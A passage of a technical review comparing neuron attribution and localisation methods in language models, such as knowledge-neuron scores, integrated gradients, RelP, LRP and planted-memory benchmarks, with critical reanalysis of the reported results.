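Dai and colleagues compared their knowledge-neuron score with activation size on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. Each fact had several differently worded prompts, and for each prompt they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that recurred across a set share of the fact's prompts, because a neuron tied to one wording probably has little to do with the fact itself. Each score yielded about four neurons per fact.

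Zeroing the neurons with high knowledge-neuron scores lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Zeroing the most active neurons lowered that probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%.

Selecting neurons by activation size worked badly because it picked neurons that fire on almost any text. Their average activation was 2.47 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random prompts. For the knowledge neurons, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02. Two facts with different relations also shared about half of their most active neurons but almost none of their knowledge neurons.

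Activation size was a weak baseline for the knowledge-neuron score, and testing by zeroing neurons favors that score. The results are still good evidence that a few of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons can matter to its prediction of a fact. They don't show whether integrated gradients finds those neurons better than a single gradient would.

The effect also varies greatly between models and tasks. In *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) applied the same score to three small language models that they had fine-tuned to check claims, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and answer commonsense questions. For each input, they zeroed the 100 highest-scoring MLP neurons and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of unchanged predictions, with the result of zeroing 100 random neurons in brackets.

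| Model | Checking claims | Sentence inference | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 67.8 (99.9) | 95.0 (99.8) | 100.0 (99.3) |
| Pythia-410m | 99.8 (99.9) | 99.8 (99.9) | 99.8 (99.7) |
| BLOOM-560m | 68.8 (99.8) | 94.7 (99.9) | 99.7 (99.5) |

Intervening on the selected neurons changed almost a third of the fact-checking predictions in two models, but very few in Pythia. On the commonsense questions, intervening on random neurons changed slightly more predictions than intervening on the selected ones in all three models.

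When Yu and colleagues kept only the top neuron and zeroed every other MLP neuron, the models still made the same prediction in 65–89% of cases. Keeping one random neuron worked about as well. They conclude that much of the models' knowledge lies outside the MLP neurons. If so, even a perfect ranking of those neurons would have had little effect on some tasks. But a badly damaged model may also give the most common label to nearly every input, which would match many of the original predictions by chance.

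### Eight scores without gradients

Yu and Ananiadou compared more scores on two larger models, GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. They took trivia questions whose answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month, and kept those where the model already ranked the correct answer in its top ten predictions. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons and ran the model again.

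The table gives the average probability of the correct answer and, for Llama-7B, its average reciprocal rank. Lower values mean the score found more important neurons. "Rank of the answer" is the answer's position among the tokens that a neuron's output vector favours.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | Uses the answer | GPT-2 Large, probability | Llama-7B, probability | Llama-7B, reciprocal rank |
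|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | – | 7.1% | 21.5% | 0.551 |
| Rise in log-probability | yes | 3.4% | 9.2% | 0.312 |
| Rise in probability | yes | 3.7% | 10.0% | 0.345 |
| Log-probability from the neuron alone | yes | 3.6% | 10.8% | 0.339 |
| Activation size ÷ rank of the answer | yes | 4.0% | 13.0% | 0.389 |
| 1 ÷ rank of the answer | yes | 5.8% | 18.1% | 0.493 |
| Size of output vector | no | 7.1% | 21.3% | 0.549 |
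| Activation size × size of output vector | no | 8.1% | 22.6% | 0.523 |
| Activation size | no | 8.6% | 22.9% | 0.529 |

The clearest difference is between scores that use the answer and scores that do not. Removing the most active neurons made the correct answer more probable in both GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B, and in GPT-2 Large it also raised the average reciprocal rank from 0.361 to 0.439. The three scores based on the answer's probability differed modestly.

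None of the eight scores uses gradients. Yu and Ananiadou argue that methods based on gradients or repeated interventions take too much computation to apply to every neuron in a large model, and they leave that comparison to future work. Their argument holds for long path integrals and for patching neurons one at a time, but gradient times activation takes little enough computation to include. It would have been an informative comparison because it can assign importance to the query neurons that the readout misses.

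Zeroing more neurons had a much stronger effect. Zeroing 100 MLP neurons and 200 attention-layer neurons lowered the probability of Llama-7B's correct answer by 99.6%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. However, the researchers chose these neurons separately for each sentence, and only about 14% of the top neurons in Llama-7B recurred in more than half of the sentences with the same type of answer.

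### One set of neurons for a concept

Kavuri and colleagues designed NEAT to find a single set of neurons for a whole concept. In GPT-2 Large, they used it to choose ten neurons for hate speech, zeroed them and measured the average probability the model assigned to the correct last token of hateful Wikipedia comments. This was 0.000005, compared with 0.10 for neurons chosen by the rise in log-probability on single sentences and 0.007 for neurons chosen by activation size.

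The test used only ten comments, all from the sample of 2,000 used to build the concept vector. With so few, a single comment can determine the average. We would expect an average of 0.10 if one token kept a probability near 1 and the other nine fell almost to zero. The average log-probabilities fit this explanation and reverse the order of the two baselines, with −10.9 for the rise in log-probability and −5.2 for activation size.

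Kavuri and colleagues argue that neurons chosen on one sentence don't work on others, but their results for the strongest baseline only partly support this. The table gives the log-probability of the correct token for the pairs of comments they report. Lower values mean more damage.

| Comment used to choose neurons | Comment tested | Rise in log-probability | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −14.5 | −11.6 |
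| 0 | 2 | −14.4 | −12.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −8.8 | −11.6 |

NEAT did more damage in only one of the three cases. Neurons from comment 0 worked almost as well on comment 2 as on comment 0 itself.

It is also doubtful that the test measured anything specific to hate speech. After zeroing neurons chosen by the size of their output vectors, the correct token still had an average probability of 0.987, so the intact model probably gave it a probability near 1. Tokens that predictable may just be closing punctuation. After zeroing NEAT's neurons, the correct token was about a quarter as likely as under a uniform guess among the model's 50,257 tokens. General damage to the model could explain this drop, and the test included no harmless text that could rule it out.

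The results on gender are more convincing because the damage was selective. Kavuri and colleagues gave the model short biographies and compared the total probability of masculine words with that of feminine words. The intact model favoured the correct gender for 98% of men and 95% of women. Zeroing one "female" neuron reduced the figure for women to 14% and left the figure for men at 98%. Zeroing three "male" neurons reduced the figure for men to 12% and raised the figure for women to 99%. A model that always favoured feminine words would score 100% for women, so this rise doesn't mean that the model got better at recognising them. The researchers didn't test any other score on this task.

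They also used 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes. The intact model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% after they zeroed eleven male or eleven female neurons. They treat 50% as the ideal, but a model that could no longer distinguish the sentences would also score about 50%.

### RelP and integrated gradients on verb agreement

Arora and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between strong methods for scoring individual neurons. They tested RelP against IG-activations, which they computed in ten steps. They used four kinds of sentence in which the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a singular or plural verb. The simplest kind had only a short subject before the verb, such as "The parents". Others put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or added a relative clause.

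About 200 neurons selected with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness under mean ablation, in a model with 458,752 MLP neurons at every position in the sentence. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes.

RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when the researchers scored neurons from single sentences, with a baseline of zero, instead of from pairs of sentences. The same was true when they replaced mean ablation with zero ablation in the test. RelP's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due only to a favorable choice of reference value.

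Ten steps may be too few for an accurate path integral in a model this deep, so part of the difference may come from numerical error rather than the definition of the score. The comparisons also leave out conductance.

The choice of unit mattered more than the choice of score. With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The activations are the values just after the nonlinear function, one for each neuron, while the outputs are the 4,096 numbers that the whole MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to develop distinct roles.

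A neuron's output vector usually has nonzero values in most of the 4,096 coordinates. Keeping one important neuron's contribution may therefore require keeping many output coordinates, along with everything other neurons add to them. Researchers who used MLP outputs as "neurons" in earlier circuit studies could easily have concluded that neurons were a poor unit of analysis. With activations and RelP together, neurons did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent activations using a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

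Activations also had an advantage over outputs in Gemma-2-2B, again about a hundredfold, and in Gemma-2-9B. But Arora and colleagues do not report comparing RelP with integrated gradients on the Gemma models, so the evidence that RelP ranks individual neurons better comes from one model and one type of task.

The researchers also used RelP to study how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP identified 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. The researchers could choose any multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, which made it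 easier to find one that worked. They got a stronger result from a single neuron, which they tested on all 50 questions of this type. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

### Results for larger components

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on Llama 3.1 with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The units here are whole attention heads and MLPs, so the results don't show how well a method ranks individual neurons. The table gives CMD, where lower is better. EAP is edge attribution patching, and NAP is node attribution patching, which scores the components themselves. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard science questions from ARC.

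| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NAP | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| NAP with integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP with IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
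| EAP with IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The figures support only a tie between RelP and EAP on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. RelP was the sole winner only on the hard science questions. The rounded figures average 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for EAP. The researchers also reported the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a slight advantage.

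EAP, which uses a single gradient, did better on average than both versions with integrated gradients. Scoring connections instead of components made a much larger difference than changing the formula. Similarly, for neurons, the choice between activations and outputs made a much larger difference than the formula.

### Removing weight rows from five models

Eswar and colleagues asked which parts of a model can be removed while it still predicts ordinary text. They ranked the rows of all the attention and MLP weight matrices together, between 377,000 and 3.5 million rows per model. Their seven rankings were random order, average weight size, Wanda, activation size, LRP, 16-step integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and a consensus that averages the LRP and integrated gradients ranks. They computed the scores on 128 Wikipedia passages and measured perplexity on 256 others.

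The table gives perplexity after they zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. A good ranking should keep it low.

| Ranking | LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rows removed | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Random | 548,000 | 102,000 | 762,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| Weight size | 364,000 | 48,000 | 1.05 million | 7.4 million | 317,000 |
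| Wanda | 359,000 | 347,000 | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Activation size | 94,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 188 million |
| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| Consensus | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |

LRP, integrated gradients and their consensus were far better than the other rankings on every model. LRP did better than integrated gradients on the two smallest models and worse on the other three. The consensus was best on four models and nearly tied for best on Gemma.

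These perplexity differences overstate the practical differences, because a model with a perplexity of 830 is already close to useless. Eswar and colleagues also tested the damaged models on eight sets of questions covering science, common sense and reading. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 67% correctly. After they removed 30% of the rows, accuracy was 39% with the consensus ranking, 38% with integrated gradients, 29% with LRP and 32% with the random ranking. The LRP ranking gave a perplexity about 900 times lower than the random ranking did, but the model answered no more questions correctly.

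Removing 10% of the rows from LLaMA-3.1-8B left perplexity at 18 and accuracy at 58% when the rows were selected with integrated gradients. When they were selected with LRP, perplexity was 219 and accuracy was 33%, barely above the 31% for randomly selected rows.

On Gemma, the simple scores (activation size and Wanda) did better than integrated gradients when 10% of the rows were removed. Removing the rows with the lowest activation or Wanda scores left perplexity at 19.0 and accuracy at 69%, the same as in the intact model. With integrated gradients, perplexity rose to 57 and accuracy fell to 65%. Perhaps about a tenth of the ranked rows are inactive on text, for example because they belong to Gemma's image encoder. Activation size would be excellent for finding these rows, but it helps little in choosing among the rest. At 20% removal, perplexity was about 71 with integrated gradients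 and in the trillions with activation size.

Each result comes from a single run, and some of the curves are erratic. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, removing 10% of rows by the consensus ranking gave a perplexity of 257, but removing 25% gave only 75. Integrated gradients did much better at 10%, with a perplexity of 26. Eswar and colleagues did not test gradient times activation, so we don't know whether integrated gradients, which uses 16 backward passes, would outperform it.

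### Why the validity gap can favour the wrong method

Ranking by validity gap gives a different order from the one above. The next table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30% removal. The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities.

| Ranking | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 30% removed | Validity gap | Gap in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
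| Consensus | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
| Weight size | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 | 0.7 |
| Activation size | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 1.0 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.2 |

LRP has by far the largest gap, even though it does worse on the lowest-ranked rows. On a log scale, the consensus ranks first and integrated gradients second.

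LRP's lead in the gap is also unstable. When Eswar and colleagues removed the top 35% of rows instead of 30%, perplexity fell from 8.32 million to 1.40 million under LRP but rose to 1.82 million under integrated gradients, which then had the larger gap.

On other models, weight size even scores better than LRP on the gap, which was about 44 times as large as LRP's on Qwen3-8B and 58 times as large on Gemma-3-12B. But removing the rows each method rated unimportant gave Qwen3-8B a perplexity of 7.4 million with weight size and 724 with LRP.

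A model can exceed the perplexity of uniform guessing only by confidently predicting wrong tokens. Above that level, higher perplexity no longer indicates greater damage.

Removing LRP's top 5% of rows from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity to 1.29 billion. Perplexity fell to 37 million at 30% removal and stayed at about 152,000 from 55% onwards. Qwen3 has about 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the model was probably so damaged that it gave every token roughly the same probability. The validity gap counts this as an improvement over the earlier, confidently wrong predictions, and so lowers a ranking's score for removing more of what the model had learned.

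One remedy is to cap perplexity at the uniform level and take logarithms. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this gives gaps of 7.6 for the consensus, 7.2 for integrated gradients, 5.0 for LRP and 0 for the other four rankings. But removing the highest-ranked rows reaches the cap in every case, so this order depends only on the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows.

To compare how well the rankings identify indispensable rows, researchers would need to remove far fewer rows. Even at 5%, the smallest removal in the study, perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B was 611,000 with LRP, 653,000 with integrated gradients and 715,000 with activation size, compared with 101 when random rows were removed. Activation size may therefore be quite good at finding rows the model needs, even though it is very poor at finding those that can be removed safely.

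## Controls and known answers: checking that the comparison measures what it should

Removing the 30% of rows that LRP ranked lowest harmed LLaMA-3.1-8B's predictions far less than removing random rows. LRP may be able to identify unneeded rows, but the two selections also take different numbers of rows from each layer, and that alone could explain much of the gap. Stricter controls can separate these explanations. In a few experiments, researchers have gone further and built in a correct answer that they knew in advance.

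### What each control rules out

Removing an equal number of random neurons shows whether any removal of that size would have had the same effect. This control is easy to beat. If damage to the first layer breaks the model, a method that avoids that layer and otherwise chooses at random will do far better than a fully random selection, which will almost always include some first-layer neurons.

A layer-matched control picks neurons at random but takes the same number from each layer as the attribution method did. A method that beats this control must have found particular neurons, not just the right layers. Eswar and colleagues count each weight matrix as a layer, so their control probably also takes the same number of rows from each kind of matrix.

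They tested whether averaging the LRP and integrated-gradients ranks into a consensus helps simply by diluting LRP's mistakes, whatever the second ranking contains. They kept the LRP ranks, shuffled the integrated-gradients ranks among the rows and averaged the two as before.

The table gives perplexity after removing rows that each rule treats as unimportant, with a cut-off of 30%.

| Rows removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
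|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Random | 762,286 | 7.19 million |
| Random, matched to LRP's layers | 459 | 649 |
| Random, matched to integrated gradients' layers | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Consensus | 66.1 | 187 |
| In the lowest 30% of both methods | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| In LRP's lowest 30% only | 28.0 | 63.1 |
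| In integrated gradients' lowest 30% only | 28.3 | 41.7 |

The consensus ranking beats both layer-matched controls, so Eswar and colleagues rightly conclude that the choice of layers alone doesn't explain its success. The choice of layers still explains a lot. For LLaMA, it accounts for about 70% of integrated gradients' improvement over random rows, measured on a log scale. LRP did worse than its layer-matched control on both models, so at this removal rate its whole advantage over random rows came from its choice of layers, and its choice of rows within them did slight harm.

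The shuffled-rank result is also not clear-cut. The real consensus did better, so the integrated-gradients ranks contributed something. But averaging LRP with noise reduced perplexity from 830 to 119, about three quarters of the real consensus's improvement (830 to 66.1) on a log scale. If the shuffle covered the whole list, some 38% of the removed rows would have come from outside LRP's lowest 30%, which we might expect to raise perplexity. Perhaps LRP concentrates its removals too heavily in certain places and the noise spreads them out.

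### Where the two methods agree and disagree

Removing only the rows that both methods placed in their lowest 30% barely affected LLaMA. Eswar and colleagues treat agreement between the methods as a strong sign that a row is safe to remove. They also found that removing rows chosen by only one method gave lower perplexity than removing the consensus rows, and suggest that disagreement is an even stronger signal than agreement.

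These comparisons probably involve different numbers of rows. In LLaMA, both methods ranked 65.9% of the rows in the consensus selection in their lowest 30%. The two methods therefore share at least 19.8% of all rows, which leaves at most 10.2% that only one method selected. Removing 10% of rows by the consensus ranking gave a perplexity of 16.2, compared with 28.0 and 28.3 for removing the rows on which the methods disagree. Unless the researchers added rows to bring these two sets up to 30%, the sets' advantage comes from removing fewer rows.

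The near-perfect result for the shared rows is also puzzling. These rows should include most of the consensus ranking's lowest 10%, yet removing that smaller set did more damage than removing the shared rows. Either the perplexity curve is erratic here, or the set of shared rows tested was smaller than its definition implies.

### A stable ranking can still be wrong

Some researchers judge a ranking by whether it stays the same when they compute it from different data, which takes much less work than an intervention test. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows computed from eight and from 128 text samples. They measured overlap as the number of rows in both lowest-30% sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

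| Ranking | Rank correlation | Overlap | Perplexity, 8 samples | Perplexity, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 196,927 | 360,083 |
| Activation size | 0.994 | 0.93 | 190,640 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 123 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.73 | 79 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 1,092 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings, Wanda and activation size, were by far the worst at finding rows the model could do without. Ranking by weight size, which is perfectly stable because it uses no text, also failed.

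Stability rules out a ranking that reflects accidents of the sample, but a method can make the same mistake on every sample. Instability isn't always harmful, because a model may have many rows it can spare. Computing the scores on web text instead of Wikipedia changed the integrated-gradients selection considerably (overlap 0.77) and raised perplexity from 98 to 206. For activation size, the overlap was 0.94 and perplexity rose from 139,874 to 264,304.

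### Planting a sentence in known neurons

Controls show whether a ranking beats some alternative, but not how close it is to the right answer. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) created cases with a known answer by planting information in chosen neurons. Their study used GPT-2 and Pythia models and predates scores such as RelP.

The INJ benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected. For each sentence, a fresh copy of the model is trained until it has memorised the sentence, with only the output vectors of a random 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons allowed to change. Each method then has to find those neurons.

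Chang and colleagues compared five methods. Zero-Out is exhaustive ablation. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. IG is the IG-activations score with a baseline of zero. Slimming and Hard Concrete are learned masks trained to preserve the memorised text. Slimming's mask values often end up between 0 and 1, while Hard Concrete pushes them towards 0 or 1, which is closer to removing neurons.

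The table gives recall, the percentage of planted neurons that a method found when it could select as many neurons as had been planted. The first number in each cell is for 1% planted and the second for 0.1%.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5, 56.4 | 29.7, 47.5 | 34.3, 48.5 | 36.8, 46.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1, 58.9 | 19.3, 35.4 | 37.0, 48.3 | 39.9, 48.5 |
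| Zero-Out | 24.9, 54.1 | 4.1, 14.3 | 10.6, 16.5 | – |
| IG | 20.5, 53.5 | 4.3, 13.8 | 11.6, 18.0 | 12.8, 29.3 |
| Activations | 3.0, 11.1 | 2.1, 7.5 | 7.8, 21.6 | 7.9, 34.0 |
| Random | 1.0, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.1 |

Every method did better than chance, and the learned masks did best on every model. When 0.1% of the neurons were planted and five times that number of guesses were allowed, Hard Concrete, one of these masks, found between 68% and 94% of the planted neurons.

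A recall of 50% may understate how well a method works, because the model may not use every neuron that the researchers trained. Chang and colleagues planted the smaller share partly because a model with fewer neurons available is more likely to need all of them. Recall rose with the smaller share, even though random guessing was only a tenth as successful.

INJ tests whether a method finds where training stored the sentence, which is slightly different from attribution because the output may depend more on other neurons. Zero-Out measures exactly how much the loss rises when one neuron is silenced, yet it found only 14.3% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL, even with the smaller share. The model may also need many neurons that the planting never touched, such as those it uses for any English sentence, and planted neurons may substitute for one another.

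Planting may also leave traces that make the neurons easier to find. The Activations method beat IG on both Pythia models when 0.1% of neurons were planted. The Activations score includes the length of a neuron's output vector, which training may have increased.

### Deleting memorised text

No one chooses where a model stores the text it memorises in ordinary training, so Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark for this case, DEL, which removes the selected neurons and checks whether the model forgets the text. They collected 505 memorised passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, quotations, licence terms and contact details. They gave the model the start of a passage and measured the percentage of the remaining tokens it predicted correctly, which was close to 100% before they removed any neurons.

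The experiment zeroes neurons because this gives little freedom to change the model's behaviour, whereas editing weights by gradient descent can succeed even in the wrong place. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest, first for the target passage and then as an average for the other memorised passages.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
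|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1, −4.8 | −53.2, −10.5 | −57.7, −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8, −6.4 | −45.1, −7.0 | −48.7, −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1, −4.8 | −25.9, −2.5 | – |
| IG | −40.8, −3.4 | −30.3, −2.1 | −32.3, −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5, −4.7 | −25.5, −6.1 | −26.8, −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.3, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

The two benchmarks give broadly the same ranking, with learned masks first, Zero-Out and IG close together, and Activations usually last. DEL alone would favour the masks, because they are trained by scaling neurons towards zero and then tested by zeroing them. INJ involves no removal at test time, so this similarity between training and testing can't explain why the masks also come first there. Chang and colleagues think masks do better because they are optimised over many neurons at once. Zero-Out scores each neuron by its individual effect, and these scores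 did not predict well the effect of removing many neurons together.

Learned masks were also much faster than the path integral. Scoring one passage in Pythia-6.9B took 0.3 seconds with Activations, 12 seconds with Slimming, one minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with IG and 8.5 hours with Zero-Out.

The masks did more damage to other memorised text, which Chang and colleagues describe as a trade-off between deleting the target and sparing the rest. But some of the difference arises because the table compares methods at equal numbers of neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing only 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the score by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the other passages, which is about as selective as IG at 0.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, IG was still more selective when the methods damaged the target by similar amounts.

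Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one postal address in GPT-2 XL often damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and passages from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible also affected one another. The method may be imprecise, or the model may store related passages in shared neurons. DEL provides no way to tell which, because it has no independent record of where each passage is stored.

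### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group's people could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text in the same training run could change any weight. This is closer to how a model normally learns than the method of Chang and colleagues, who trained each copy of a model on a single sentence.

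Boglioni and colleagues then tested methods for unlearning, which try to make a model forget particular data. They used AUC to measure how well the changes to each weight distinguished the weights that held the data from the rest. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that held the data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen weight that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, and the other two methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, did no better. A method given the correct locations scored 0.915.

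SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as the method with the known locations. The researchers then gave the models a little further training on other people's details and asked again. More addresses resurfaced after SimNPO than after the method with the known locations, and many more resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO held up as well as the method with the known locations.

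A change in output can therefore look like successful removal when the method has mostly altered other weights. However, LACUNA evaluates unlearning and doesn't directly test neuron attribution scores, and it could hardly do so in its present form. Its planted weights are scattered at random, so a row of 4,096 eligible weights contains about 205 from each group. Because every neuron holds roughly the same share of every group's weights, no ranking of whole neurons could separate the groups. The same problem limits any method that chooses whole components, as AlphaEdit and MemFlex do.

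Measured effects are another kind of reference answer. Dhawan's fruit fly experiment measured the effects of removing connections, but only one class at a time.

### Probing as a substitute

Planting data takes a lot of compute, and even ordinary removal tests require many runs of the model. Some researchers instead train a probe on the top-ranked neurons and use its accuracy to judge the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov found two problems with this.

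A probe's own ability can hide the quality of the neuron ranking it is used to test. One study paired two types of probe with seven rankings, including random and reversed ones, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half the combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The generally more accurate probe was also more prone to memorising which label went with which word. A control task can detect this memorisation by giving each word a random label and checking whether the probe learns those labels.

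The second problem is that a model need not use the information a probe finds. Antverg and Belinkov's evidence for this was the experiment in which the simple ranking by difference in averages did better than the probes' rankings. Their intervention was

h_j → h_j + α_j · [mean_j(new label) − mean_j(old label)]

where α_j falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. This gives the simple ranking an advantage, since it selects the neurons with the largest differences in averages and the intervention moves those neurons furthest. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much better the simple ranking is.

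The same experiments show that an intervention can miss neurons that matter. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in an early layer changed 49% of the model's predictions, while zeroing the same 50 changed 1%. In most combinations, the researchers could zero about 400 of that layer's 768 neurons without effect. Anyone who used only zeroing would have concluded that the model didn't use these neurons.

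### Agreement between methods as a substitute

Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, proposed comparing neuron rankings by how much they agree. They reasoned that neurons identified by several methods are more likely to be important. This comparison requires neither a known answer nor an intervention.

Agreement between attribution methods is persuasive only if they tend to make different mistakes. Wanda and activation size share the weakness of ignoring the later layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, their rankings had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for LRP and integrated gradients, but they did far worse than the second pair in the removal test. Both rankings were also negatively correlated with those of LRP and integrated gradients, so the result of a vote would depend heavily on how many methods of each kind were included.

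Low agreement between two methods can be just as misleading. If a model has several groups of neurons that can perform the same function, the methods may find different groups and both be right. Boglioni and colleagues add that treating one attribution method's results as the correct answers when testing another is circular, because it shows only whether the two agree.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique sets

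People often describe a set of neurons that passes one of these tests as "the" neurons behind a behaviour, which can mean that the set is sufficient, necessary or unique. A set is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, necessary if the behaviour disappears when the set is ablated, and unique if no other set of the same size or smaller is sufficient.

In the two-neuron network F = min(h1 + h2, 1), h1 is sufficient but not necessary, and it is not the only sufficient neuron. If the output is h1·h2 instead, h1 is necessary but not sufficient, and the pair is the only sufficient set.

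| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the selected neurons | The set is sufficient | Whether the model needs it |
| Remove the selected neurons | The set as a whole is necessary | Which of its neurons matter |
| Beat random or layer-matched sets | The effect is unusual for a set of this kind | Whether a few other sets do as well |
| Recover planted neurons | The method finds where training stored something | Whether it works on ordinary memories |
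| Find a second sufficient set of the same size | The first set is not unique | How many others exist |

These results hold only for the replacement value used in the ablation. A probe or a comparison of rankings can't establish any of the three properties, because neither changes the model.

Eswar and colleagues use "sufficient" differently, to mean that zeroing a set of rows is enough to produce the intended effect. When that effect is the collapse of the model, the definitions above would count this as evidence that the rows are necessary. When the effect is a new behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, it shows that one edit works. Other edits also work, since LRP and integrated gradients produced refusals using largely different rows.

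Random controls are especially weak evidence of uniqueness. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and exactly one other set of ten works as well as the selected ten. A random set of ten has about a 1 in 2.6 × 10²³ chance of being that other set, so even a million random sets would almost certainly miss it. Finding one successful alternative disproves uniqueness, but proving it requires testing every set of the same size or smaller, which is feasible only within small groups such as Yavuz's 12 neurons.

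## Why the best method changes with the model and the task

No attribution method has been best in every comparison. Internal influence predicted ablation effects fairly well in an image network but got their direction wrong in a sentiment network. LRP was better than integrated gradients (IG) at finding spare rows in the two smallest language models but worse in the three larger ones. In the second half of their study, Eswar and colleagues used LRP and IG to make four chat models refuse harmful requests on five topics, which gives 20 direct comparisons.

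### Choosing rows that make a model refuse

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the topics were hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. For each topic, the researchers took 64 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. They looked for rows that push the model to comply specifically with the harmful request, because zeroing those rows should make it refuse.

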